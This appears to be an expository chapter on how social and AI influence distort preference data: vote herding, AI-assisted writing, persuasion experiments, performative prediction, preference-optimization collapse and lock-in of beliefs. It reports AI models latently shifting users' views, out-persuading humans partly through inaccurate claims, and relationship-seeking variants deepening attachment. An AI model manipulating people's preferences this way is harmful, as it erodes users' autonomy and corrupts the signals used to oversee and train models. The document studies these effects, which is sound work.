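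In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a social news site either one false up-vote or one false down-vote, and left the rest alone as a comparison. A false up-vote made later readers more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score on average. False down-votes had no such lasting effect, because readers tended to correct them. The change came partly from more people voting and only partly from people voting differently, so a learner can't conclude from a higher total that anyone's opinion of the comment improved.

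These experiments are much better evidence of influence than any correlation between friends, but they show less about preferences. Someone who downloads a popular song may be using the download count to decide what to try, and may not like the song any more because of it. The size of the effect also depends on the site and how it displayed the numbers. A learner can't subtract the average effect of one false vote from the scores on another site, where the early votes were genuine and may have been deserved.

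### Is there a preference underneath?

The participants who saw no download counts give a benchmark for what people would choose without influence. It makes sense in that experiment because the songs were unfamiliar and the influence consisted of information on a screen. One view of preferences extends this to life in general. Each person has an initial preference, other people push what she says away from it, and the learner's job is to undo the push. With known weights this is a line of arithmetic. In the two-person case,

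s₁ = (x₁ − w·x₂) / (1 − w)

and a learner that somehow knew w could recover what each resident wanted before they talked. It would then recommend what suits those initial preferences and treat the rest as distortion.

The opposing view is that social experience makes up most of a preference, so subtracting it would leave little. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other economic institutions help form the preferences of people who live under them, whereas economists had usually taken preferences as given. Leibo and colleagues cite him and go further. On their account, nobody is born preferring electronic dance music to 16th-century Mongolian folk music. A person who has grown up around the folk music remembers listening to it happily many times and concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who likewise thought that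 people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

Leibo and colleagues allow for influences that aren't social, such as learning that hot coals burn, though they point out that people can learn even this from others. Much research on how people learn what to do supports their view. But as they acknowledge, this research compares social and individual learning of behavior, and their theory extends the idea to tastes. How far it extends probably varies. A resident whose asthma gets worse in traffic has a reason to want fewer cars that doesn't depend on her neighbors' opinions, although she may have learned from them that the cars are to blame.

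If their view is even mostly right, it is unclear what removing all influence would mean. A resident whom nobody had ever influenced would have no language in which to hold an opinion on the ban, and no idea of a pedestrian street or a Saturday market. Picking an earlier starting point doesn't help, because an actual resident's opinion before last month's campaign was partly shaped by last year's election, and her opinion before that was partly shaped by her parents. The initial opinions in Friedkin and Johnsen's model are also initial only relative to the discussion it covers, and group characteristics may already have shaped them.

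We can still ask what the resident would say if she hadn't seen the false votes, or if the campaigner had never knocked on her door. These questions have answers on either view, even when we can't find them from the data, but the views differ on why the answers matter. If you believe she has an initial preference underneath, removing the campaigner's influence brings the learner closer to what she really wants. Someone who believes that preferences are social throughout would say it shows what she would prefer after one fewer conversation, and the developer needs some further reason to favor that preference. The developer has such a reason in the case of the false vote count, because it deceived her. But if the campaigner told her something true about the fumes, removing his influence would make her less well informed.

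A learner built on the social view might therefore leave most influence in place and remove only the influence its developers can object to. It might also learn a community's social norms instead of individual preferences.

### Models trained on community votes

Developers already train models on the kind of votes Muchnik and his coauthors manipulated. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of comments from Reddit, a site divided into communities by topic, to predict which comment in each pair had more net votes (up-votes minus down-votes). They prefer votes to the judgments of hired annotators because annotators may give the respectable answer. In their example, an annotator picks nature documentaries over reality television because the choice looks more cultured.

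The model uses 19 attributes of a comment, of which nine concern style, such as humor and politeness, and ten are cultural values, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model rewrites comments at five levels of an attribute, changing as little else as it can, and small models learn from these versions to detect each attribute. The preference model then learns how much weight each community gives each attribute.

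Across 45 communities, the model picked the comment with more votes 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues prompted without training it on the votes. Most of that gap comes from the training, since a model trained on the votes without the attributes or time information reached 80.9 percent. Adding time information raised accuracy by nearly three percentage points, to 83.7 percent, and adding the attributes raised it by about one more. The time information may have helped the model follow changes in what a community likes. It may also have helped because votes depend partly on when a comment appears, whatever its merits.

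These figures measure how well the model predicts votes, including any that readers copied from earlier readers. If an early up-vote attracts more up-votes, a model gets a higher score for learning which comments attract early up-votes. A model could therefore reach 84.9 percent accuracy by learning what members would each choose alone, or by learning how votes attract more votes. Comparing only comments posted at about the same time would remove the advantage of being posted earlier, but not the effect of a lucky first vote.

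The weights that the model learns for each community are also hard to interpret. It gives high weight to long answers in r/AskHistorians, where people ask historians questions, and to sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance, which collects stories of people following orders too literally. Li and colleagues present these as the communities' values, and both examples are plausible. But members of a Reddit community chose to join it, see one another's votes and read the same rules, so the community combines similarity, influence and shared surroundings. Members may have liked long answers before they joined, or picked up the preference from one another. Answer length by itself also explains little of the voting in r/AskHistorians, where its correlation with votes was 0.12.

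When Li and colleagues trained the model on comments from 2022 and tested it on comments from January 2023, its accuracy fell to 69.3 percent. New topics, new members, or people copying one another could explain the drop. In Shalizi and Thomas's simulation of copying, the link between a group and its favorite choice reversed although nobody's traits had changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that up-votes may show what is popular locally rather than what is desirable.

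The reasons behind a community's votes matter little for predicting next month's votes, as long as those reasons stay the same, but they do matter once a developer uses a vote-predicting model to score an assistant's answers. If some long answers in the training data won because of a lucky early vote, the model will score the assistant's answers higher for being long, though readers voting alone might not have.

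## How a language model's output changes what people say and want

Suppose a resident asks an assistant to help her write a post about the main street. The post may sound firmer than she is because the assistant wrote half of it. Her stated view may also change, and she may tell a neighbor in her own words that she now supports the full ban. Or her preference may change lastingly, and next spring she may still want the ban enough to give up her parking space. A learner that counts posts would record one more supporter in each case.

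Researchers need a different measurement to detect each of these changes. For the text, they must compare the post with what she would have written alone. For her stated view, they must randomly assign some people to use the assistant, then ask everyone the same question after the assistant is taken away. For a lasting preference, they must find out what she wants before she uses the assistant and again long afterwards, ideally by offering her a choice in which she has to give something up. Most experiments on the subject measure stated views but not lasting preferences.

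### Text that a model wrote

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much public writing came from language models by late 2024. Its method estimates the share of assisted text in a whole collection but does not identify which documents a model helped to write. The share was roughly 18 percent in consumer complaints about financial services, up to 24 percent in corporate press releases, and just under 10 percent in job postings from small firms. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports nearly 14 percent for United Nations press releases. The complaints are the closest of these to preference data, since people write them to say what they want.

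These data end in September 2024, and growth seemed to have leveled off by then. Either most people who wanted to use a model were already doing so, or newer models wrote text that the method could no longer recognize, in which case the estimates are too low. The data also don't cover surveys or the work of paid annotators, who could also use a model to write their answers. Some researchers try to prevent this. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

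A learner also needs to know how assisted text differs from what the writer would have written alone. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or own paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry with AI help.

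The writers changed the model's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. If they were right, their own paragraphs had understated their opinions, and a learner would do better to read the assisted ones. Comparing the paragraphs can't show whether they were right. But most writers also said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme, and it did. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph to rewrite.

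Röttger and colleagues told a new group of writers about these effects, but the writers edited no more often and liked the assisted paragraphs just as much. Using a reward model to pick outputs that preserved the writer's stance reduced the distortion, but users were then less willing to accept the text.

### Words that people pick up

Even if a learner could discard every passage that a model wrote, the remaining text would still show some influence, because people adopt models' words in their own speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended) analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. It compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favors with a baseline built from other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

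The best-known example is "delve". Between 13 and 18 months after the release, it appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted. The rise was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. But in the last six months of data, through April 2026, "delve" was 15 percent below the comparison in science and technology and 35 percent below it in a general sample of podcasts. By then people recognized the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less.

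Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in speech, although the increase was distinguishable from statistical noise for only 13. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, had found early signs of this increase in talks at machine learning conferences.

Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for things in the pictures, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its choice of words. The delay was short, and the experiment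 measured a change in people's words, not in what they want. But it shows that people can pick up a model's words without knowing it, so they could not report the influence if a developer asked.

### Views after writing with an assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences and always argued that social media is good, others had an assistant that argued the opposite, and a control group wrote alone. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. In a survey that everyone took afterward without an assistant, they were also significantly more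 likely than the control group to hold their assistant's opinion.

Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion because the assistant makes one view easier to express than another, without anyone setting out to convince the writer. *Reactive Writers* (2026) gives a possible explanation: people who write with suggestions stop searching their own memories for ideas and start evaluating and developing the ones on the screen. A resident who would have remembered the fumes outside the school may instead complete a suggested sentence about parking.

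The assistant in the experiment was set up to favor one side more consistently than an ordinary assistant would. In early tests, when a person argued strongly for one side, the model's suggestions followed her opinion, so the researchers inserted a hidden instruction into her text to bring the model back to its assigned side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and might help people say what they already think.

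A later experiment by a team from Cornell University and elsewhere used more serious issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). It had 2,582 participants (Asia Business Daily, *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*). Again, those who saw biased suggestions moved toward the assistant's position. Scientific American reported that they tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and that their views moved even when the researchers warned them.

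### Views after an argument

In the largest experiments, researchers tell a model to change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation. People who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o rated their agreement with the position it argued for 11.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation.

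Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Similarly, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in the UK experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The two teams used different issues in different countries, which may explain the disagreement.

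People's views shift less when the question is whom to vote for. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. After talking to the opposing candidate's chatbot, Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. Talking to a chatbot that supported their own candidate had little effect. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect could differ in ordinary use. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

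The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI models and people persuade. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a model or a person and were not told which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Compared with the control group, randomly recruited laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The models moved opinions by 13.9 points in the studies with laypeople and debaters.

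The models seem to have won because they wrote more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones did. This matters for a learner meant to remove only objectionable influence, because a false report about the fumes would move the resident's stated view about as much as a true one.

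### What remains months later

Several of these teams asked people again after some time had passed.

| What people had talked to | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect still present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, about policy | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| A chatbot, about a candidate | 1 month | about a third |
| Several models, about policy | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent |
| A human persuader, about policy | 5 to 10 months | 5 percent, too little to tell from zero |

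The figure for candidates comes from the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The rows cover different models and topics, so they don't form a single curve, but in every row most of the effect fades.

In the last follow-up on AI, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The 2,782 people who answered had spent those months reading news and talking to other people, so it is somewhat surprising that one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes still had any effect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. The argument is reasonable, but the team had not registered this follow-up in advance, and a survey rating measures only a stated view.

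They also had people talk with a model or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then let them donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another pound and asked again. Neither effect was detectable by then, so there is no sign that the model made people want to give more in general.

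### Trials of repeated use

One conversation is a poor model of daily use of an assistant. In the policy experiments, people could return for several sessions, but each session within a study covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. Randomized trials that expose people to an assistant for weeks and measure what they want before and after are much rarer than single-conversation experiments.

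*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to a warm one that shared supposed experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the versions and asked them at the start and end of the month how much they wanted AI companionship in future.

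People with the relationship-seeking versions wanted it 5.8 points more on a 100-point scale than people with the relationship-avoiding versions. Because this compares two kinds of assistant, part of the difference could come from the relationship-avoiding versions putting people off. The effect was largest for moderately relationship-seeking versions and smaller for the most relationship-seeking one.

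By contrast, people's greater enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions faded with use. They found these versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet users' sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers measured each week, grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A month of using them produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. A developer who collected ratings after only one session would therefore overestimate how much people would go on enjoying such an assistant and miss their growing attachment to it.

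In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered the same question a month later. The kind of assistant made no detectable difference to how much they wanted AI companionship. Comparing the two trials doesn't establish that repetition turns a passing effect into a lasting one, because the trials also differed in timing. The daily users answered at the end of their month of use, while the others had gone a month without the assistant. Kirk and colleagues also did not randomly assign people between the trials. There is good evidence that a month of use can change what people want from AI while they are using it, but not about how long the change would last after they stopped, or whether other preferences, such as those about a main street, would change in the same way.

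### Small effects on many people

An effect of one or two points is too small to matter to one resident, who may vary by more than that between a good morning and a bad one. But it can mislead a learner that combines many people's words if the same model pushes them all the same way.

Neighbors also influence one another, but a persuasive neighbor reaches only one street, and someone on the next street may argue for the opposite. Over a thousand streets, these influences largely cancel out. An assistant that everyone uses can push people on every street in the same direction, so its influence is less likely to cancel out.

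To put this in numbers, write a resident's expressed support for the full ban as

y = t + p + e

where t is the support she would have expressed without the assistant, p is the assistant's push, and e is everything else that affects what she says. Suppose p is the same for everyone, while e averages zero and is independent from one person to the next, with a standard deviation of s. The average of n posts will then miss the average of t by p plus a random error whose typical size is s/√n. If s is 20 points and p is 1 point, the errors are as follows.

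| Number of people posting | Typical random error | Error from the assistant's push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 1 point |

With 100 people, random error hides the one-point push, but with a million, the push is fifty times the random error. A learner that assumes all errors are independent will then be confident in an answer that is wrong by one point, which could change its decision. If the weekend ban would have averaged 60 points and the full ban 59.5, a one-point push toward the full ban puts the full ban first, and collecting more posts makes the learner more confident in the wrong order.

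Not everyone uses an assistant, so the error is proportionally smaller. If three people in ten had a conversation that left a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the average would move by 0.57 points. That is still nearly three times the random error with 10,000 people.

The argument depends on the models pushing people in a common direction. The persuasion experiments don't show that they do, because the researchers told the models which side to take. If half the town asks an assistant for arguments in favor of the ban and half for arguments against it, the effects on the average could cancel out. Using assistants from several companies would also help if their models pushed in different directions, but Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions of writers in much the same way. On 18 of the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, all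 three had significant effects in the same direction, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions on any quality.

A common effect can also mislead a learner without changing the average. If AI help makes supporters of the full ban sound more committed and opponents sound more opposed by the same amount, average support stays the same, but the posts contain fewer signs of people who could accept the weekend ban, which few posts mentioned to begin with.

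People who never use an assistant may be affected too, since they read what its users write. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted text persuaded readers more when it was more distorted. To illustrate how far such influence could spread, Yakura and colleagues simulated people who copy words from those around them. A source that always used one word and was linked to many people spread it much more widely than a randomly placed speaker who also always used it, and the word reached people who had no contact with the source. The simulation doesn't estimate how much this happens in reality, but it shows why a learner can't assume that residents without an assistant are unaffected by it.

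## What happens when the learner is retrained on people it has influenced

Suppose the assistant's advice raises the share of posts favoring the full ban by one percentage point, and the company trains the next version on those posts. That version may recommend the ban a little more often and raise the share again. After many rounds, the total shift could still be about one point, or it could be thirty. We can't tell which from the persuasion experiments, because the researchers measured how a model changed people's views but didn't train a new model on what people said afterward.

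### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. A forecast that flour will run out can lead shoppers to empty the shelves, and a forecast of a traffic jam can keep drivers away. In their review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first kind self-fulfilling and the second self-negating. In machine learning, they write, performativity often appears as distribution shift, meaning that new data no longer resemble the training data. A developer who sees such a shift might think that people had changed independently of the model.

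The standard framework comes from an earlier paper, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. In this framework, the distribution depends on the model in use. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the developer has deployed that model. Retraining then follows the rule

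θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(now))

where the loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it helped to produce gives the same model back.

A stable model is not necessarily the best achievable one. When the developer retrains, she compares all candidate models on data that people produced under the current model. To find the best one, she would have to judge each candidate on the data that people would produce if she deployed it.

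Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable point. The condition involves three numbers. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The number γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

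and there are cases in which it never settles once ε reaches γ/β. The stable point also lies close to the best achievable one when ε is small. So a weak enough influence on people does limited harm to the model's predictions, however many times the developer retrains.

This result requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which it generally isn't for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the framework so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits an assistant, since residents respond to its answers.

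### A town that settles at 69 percent

Suppose that without an assistant, 55 percent of residents would choose the full ban (option A) over the weekend ban (option B). With an assistant, each resident gives half the weight to her own view and half to its advice. If x is the share for A that the learner last observed, and r(x) is the probability that it recommends A, the next share will be

next share = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × r(x)

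If the learner favors the more common answer according to the rule r(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), then at x = 0.55 it recommends A about 60 percent of the time, which moves the share to 0.575. Repeated retraining raises the share to 0.598, then 0.619, and it eventually settles near 0.693. The lead for the full ban grows from 10 points to nearly 39, even though nobody has learned anything new about the street.

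A learner that recommends A with probability x, matching A's current share, leaves the share at 0.55. If an accident raised the share to 0.65, the next rounds would bring it down to 0.60, then 0.575, and so on back toward 0.55. If the learner instead always recommended the more popular option, the share would jump to 0.775 and stay there. People in this example are equally easy to influence in all three cases, so the distortion comes from how the learner turns shares into advice.

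In the example with squared errors, γ/β equals 1, so the convergence condition requires that a one-point change in the learner's estimate change the next share by less than one point. Under the squared rule, the share changes by 0.97 points near 55 percent and by 0.64 points near 69 percent. The condition holds, but only barely at the start, so a small first step leads to a large total shift.

A weight of one half is far larger than the persuasion experiments suggest for one conversation. The next table shows results for different weights under the same squared rule.

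| Weight residents give the advice | Share after one round | Share at which it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 69.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 84.1% |

The effects in the last two rows differ by less than one point in the first round but by about 15 points after many rounds, so a researcher who measured only the first round would miss most of the difference. At low weights, nearly the whole effect appears in the first round. How much the loop matters therefore depends on whether people who use an assistant daily give its advice a weight closer to 0.05 or to 0.5, which existing experiments don't settle.

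At a weight of 0.7, the starting point also matters. If the first batch of posts happened to show less than about 46 percent for A, retraining would lower the share to about 21 percent, even though 55 percent of residents would have chosen A on their own. The feedback loop would then restore this low share after small disturbances, which makes it a case of lock-in. At a weight of 0.5, the loop reaches the same stable share from any starting point.

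### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the distortion

When the learner's estimate is 0.693, it predicts that 69.3 percent of residents will choose A, and 69.3 percent do, in the next batch of data and every later one. A developer who checked the estimate against new posts would find no error. She would see the same posts and the same accuracy in a town where 69.3 percent had wanted the full ban all along and nobody listened to the assistant. To recover the 55 percent, she would need other data or further assumptions.

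Looking for the most accurate model wouldn't help her either. Suppose she counts A as 1 and B as 0, and measures the learner's error as the squared difference between its estimate and each resident's choice. At the stable point, the average error is about 0.213. If she deployed a learner that estimated 0.84, about 76 percent of residents would choose A, and the average error would fall to about 0.191, because people are easier to predict when more of them choose the same thing. The model with the lowest average error would therefore push residents further from what they would have chosen alone.

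*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes stability as "a vacuous guarantee of performance" in self-fulfilling settings. Its example is a prediction that a student will do badly in an exam, which may discourage her from studying and so lower her grade. In the town, if residents followed the assistant entirely and it recommended A with probability x, every value of x would be stable, so a learner that started at 10 percent would observe 10 percent forever. The paper also constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest average loss when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

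Slowing the process down doesn't solve this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that penalize large changes from one round of retraining to the next. These can help when the estimate swings back and forth. But if the learner in the town moved its estimate only halfway toward each new share, it would still settle at 0.693, just more slowly.

### How training on comparisons exaggerates a majority

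The squared rule is invented, but some real training methods also turn a modest majority into a nearly unanimous answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyzed what happens when a developer repeats such a method many times. They studied identity preference optimization, a relative of direct preference optimization that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula. For each possible response to a prompt, the method gives

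new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(k × chance of winning)

where the chance of winning is the probability that people prefer this response to one drawn from the sampled responses. The reference is a model that the trained model should stay close to, and k sets how far training can move away from it.

In practice, developers often collect comparisons of the current model's responses and also update the reference model. Chen and colleagues represent these choices with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, s, is the share of sampled responses that come from the current model. The second, r, is how closely the reference model follows the current model. At r = 0, developers always use the original reference model, and at r = 1, they replace it with the latest model in every round.

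A prompt with only two responses, A and B, shows how the majority grows. Suppose that in every round 55 percent of the people making comparisons prefer A to B, that k is 1, and that the original reference gives the two responses equal probability. A's chance of winning a comparison is then 0.05 higher than B's, whatever mixture of A and B the developer samples. In each round, the log odds of the model giving A become r times their previous value plus 0.05, so they settle at 0.05/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The model ends up giving A 51 percent of the time when r = 0, 73 percent when r = 0.95, and more than 99 percent when r = 0.99. When r = 1, the log odds rise by 0.05 every round without limit.

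Chen and colleagues prove a general version for more than two responses, where people's preferences are strongly transitive. That is, the responses have a consistent order, and for any three of them, people prefer the best to the worst at least as often as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. If r = 1, the probability of the top response goes to 1. If r is lower, the model keeps some variety, but this probability gets arbitrarily close to 1 when ks/(1 − r) is large enough. They call this collapse. A more varied reference model doesn't fundamentally prevent it, because the reference's influence shrinks with each round.

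When preferences form a cycle, like the vacationer's among the beach, the mountains and the city, the danger is that the model never settles. Let each option win its favorable comparison with probability 0.5 + m, and let the original reference and any outside samples treat the three equally. Recommending each option a third of the time is then a stable point, but an unstable balance if

r² + m²k²s²/3 > 1

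so that a model that starts slightly off balance swings around the three options forever. With m = 0.25 and all samples from the current model, this happens at k above about 6.9 when r = 0, and above about 3.0 when r = 0.9. At r = 1 it happens at any k above zero. A developer who watched such a model recommend the beach, then the city, then the mountains might think that tastes were changing quickly.

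They also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any pattern of preferences,

r + (k × s/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1

where P is the table of winning probabilities and ‖P − ½‖ measures how far it departs from even odds. For the vacation cycle with m = 0.25, this comes to r + 0.217ks < 1. When r = 0.9, convergence is guaranteed only for ks below about 0.46, well short of the value of 3.0 at which swings begin, so the condition is a cautious one. A developer can meet it by taking more comparisons from an outside source, by training less aggressively, or by keeping closer to a fixed reference.

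To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues built tables of winning probabilities from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They obtained 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, each covering four responses, and ran the update formula on them 3,000 times. Higher values of r or ks produced larger swings on the cyclic tables and less variety on the transitive ones. They did not train a language model or collect new human judgments for this test. Some of the cycles may come from their choosing at random which quality to compare each pair on, since one response could beat another on correctness and lose to a third on brevity.

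This analysis holds people's preferences fixed, so it shows that a learner can exaggerate a majority even if it influences nobody. If residents also follow its advice, the exaggerated answer affects the next comparisons, and the exaggeration and the influence can reinforce each other.

### Evidence counted twice

So far residents have only followed the assistant's advice, but they may also mistake their own opinions for independent confirmation when it repeats them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mistake with N agents, one AI and its N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In the town, this could be the level of fumes outside the school. In each round everyone takes a new measurement with some random error.

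Each agent has two estimates. Its private estimate is the average of its own measurements, and its aggregate estimate also includes what others report. Each estimate has a precision, a number that grows with the amount of evidence behind it. Agents see others' aggregate estimates but not their private ones. Each agent combines the aggregate estimates it sees with its own private estimate, giving more weight to estimates with higher precision.

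A table called the trust matrix, W, records how much each agent believes each other agent. The entry for a resident and the assistant is the factor by which she multiplies its stated precision, with 0 meaning that she ignores it and 1 that she accepts it in full. Residents don't talk to one another in the basic version. The assistant trusts each resident by the factor λ₁, and each resident trusts the assistant by the factor λ₂. If p is the list of private precisions and q the list of aggregate ones, then

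q(next) = p(next) + W × q(now)

The error is in the last term. A resident tells the assistant that the fumes seem bad. The assistant adds her report to its estimate and shares the result with everyone, including her. She takes the result as independent evidence, becomes more confident, and tells the assistant so. The assistant then counts her first report again.

Whether the repetition dies out depends on how much of it survives a round trip. Give the assistant one extra unit of precision. Each of the N − 1 residents adds λ₂ units to her own, and the assistant then adds λ₁ times that amount from each of them, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units come back. The same number follows from the largest eigenvalue of W, which is the factor η by which W multiplies precision in each step once the pattern has settled. If the assistant's precision is a and each resident's is b, then

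η × a = (N − 1) × λ₁ × b

η × b = λ₂ × a

Substituting one into the other gives η² = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so η is greater than 1 exactly when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is.

Below this threshold, repeated evidence fades and everyone's aggregate estimate converges to the true value. Above it, repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add to the total at a steady pace, so the measurements from the first rounds always outweigh later ones. Qiu and colleagues simulated 15 runs on either side of the threshold. The estimates approached the true value when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1. At exactly 1, the estimates still approached the true value, but the agents were overconfident.

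The theorem appears to contain a misprint. As written, the private estimates would have no chance of converging to the true value above the threshold. But a private estimate is the average of one agent's own measurements, so by the law of large numbers it converges to the truth however much the agent trusts anyone else. The proof in the appendix is about the aggregate estimates, and the result makes sense for those. With this correction, a resident could have measurements that average to the right answer and still believe the wrong one, because the assistant's repeated reports outweigh the measurements.

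The theorem is also weaker than "lock-in to a false belief" might suggest, because it counts any estimate that isn't exactly right as false. When the product is 1.1, each round's measurements end up with about 5 percent less weight than the previous round's. However long the process runs, the final estimate contains about as much information as 42 rounds of properly weighted measurements. If many people are measuring, that might be enough to get close to the truth. The more serious harm is that the group becomes nearly certain and hardly responds to new evidence, even if the fumes later get better or worse.

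With 100 residents and one assistant, the system crosses the threshold if both trust factors exceed 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the assistant divided its trust so that 100 residents together counted as one source, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the system would cross the threshold only if residents trusted the assistant more than their own evidence. Adding up the residents' full precisions would be correct if their reports were independent, but they stop being independent once the residents have all listened to the same assistant.

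This model is about estimating a fact, so it only partly applies to preferences. There is one true level of fumes, but there is no single true answer to how much the residents like a car-free street, and what they would like may change as they talk. A learner could still double count one resident's opinion each time its own advice led someone to repeat it, and end up far too sure of what the town wants. But the claim that the town must end up wrong doesn't apply, because it requires a fixed right answer.

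### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the people. They had 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1 Nano, discuss four opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, including the view that population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that could see the agents' beliefs. In each round, the agents consulted the authority and updated their views, with the amount of trust set in advance. GPT-4.1 then placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

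On all four topics, the agents lost most of their variety and gathered near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. The result held across eight runs. In one run, the agents started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended close together around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

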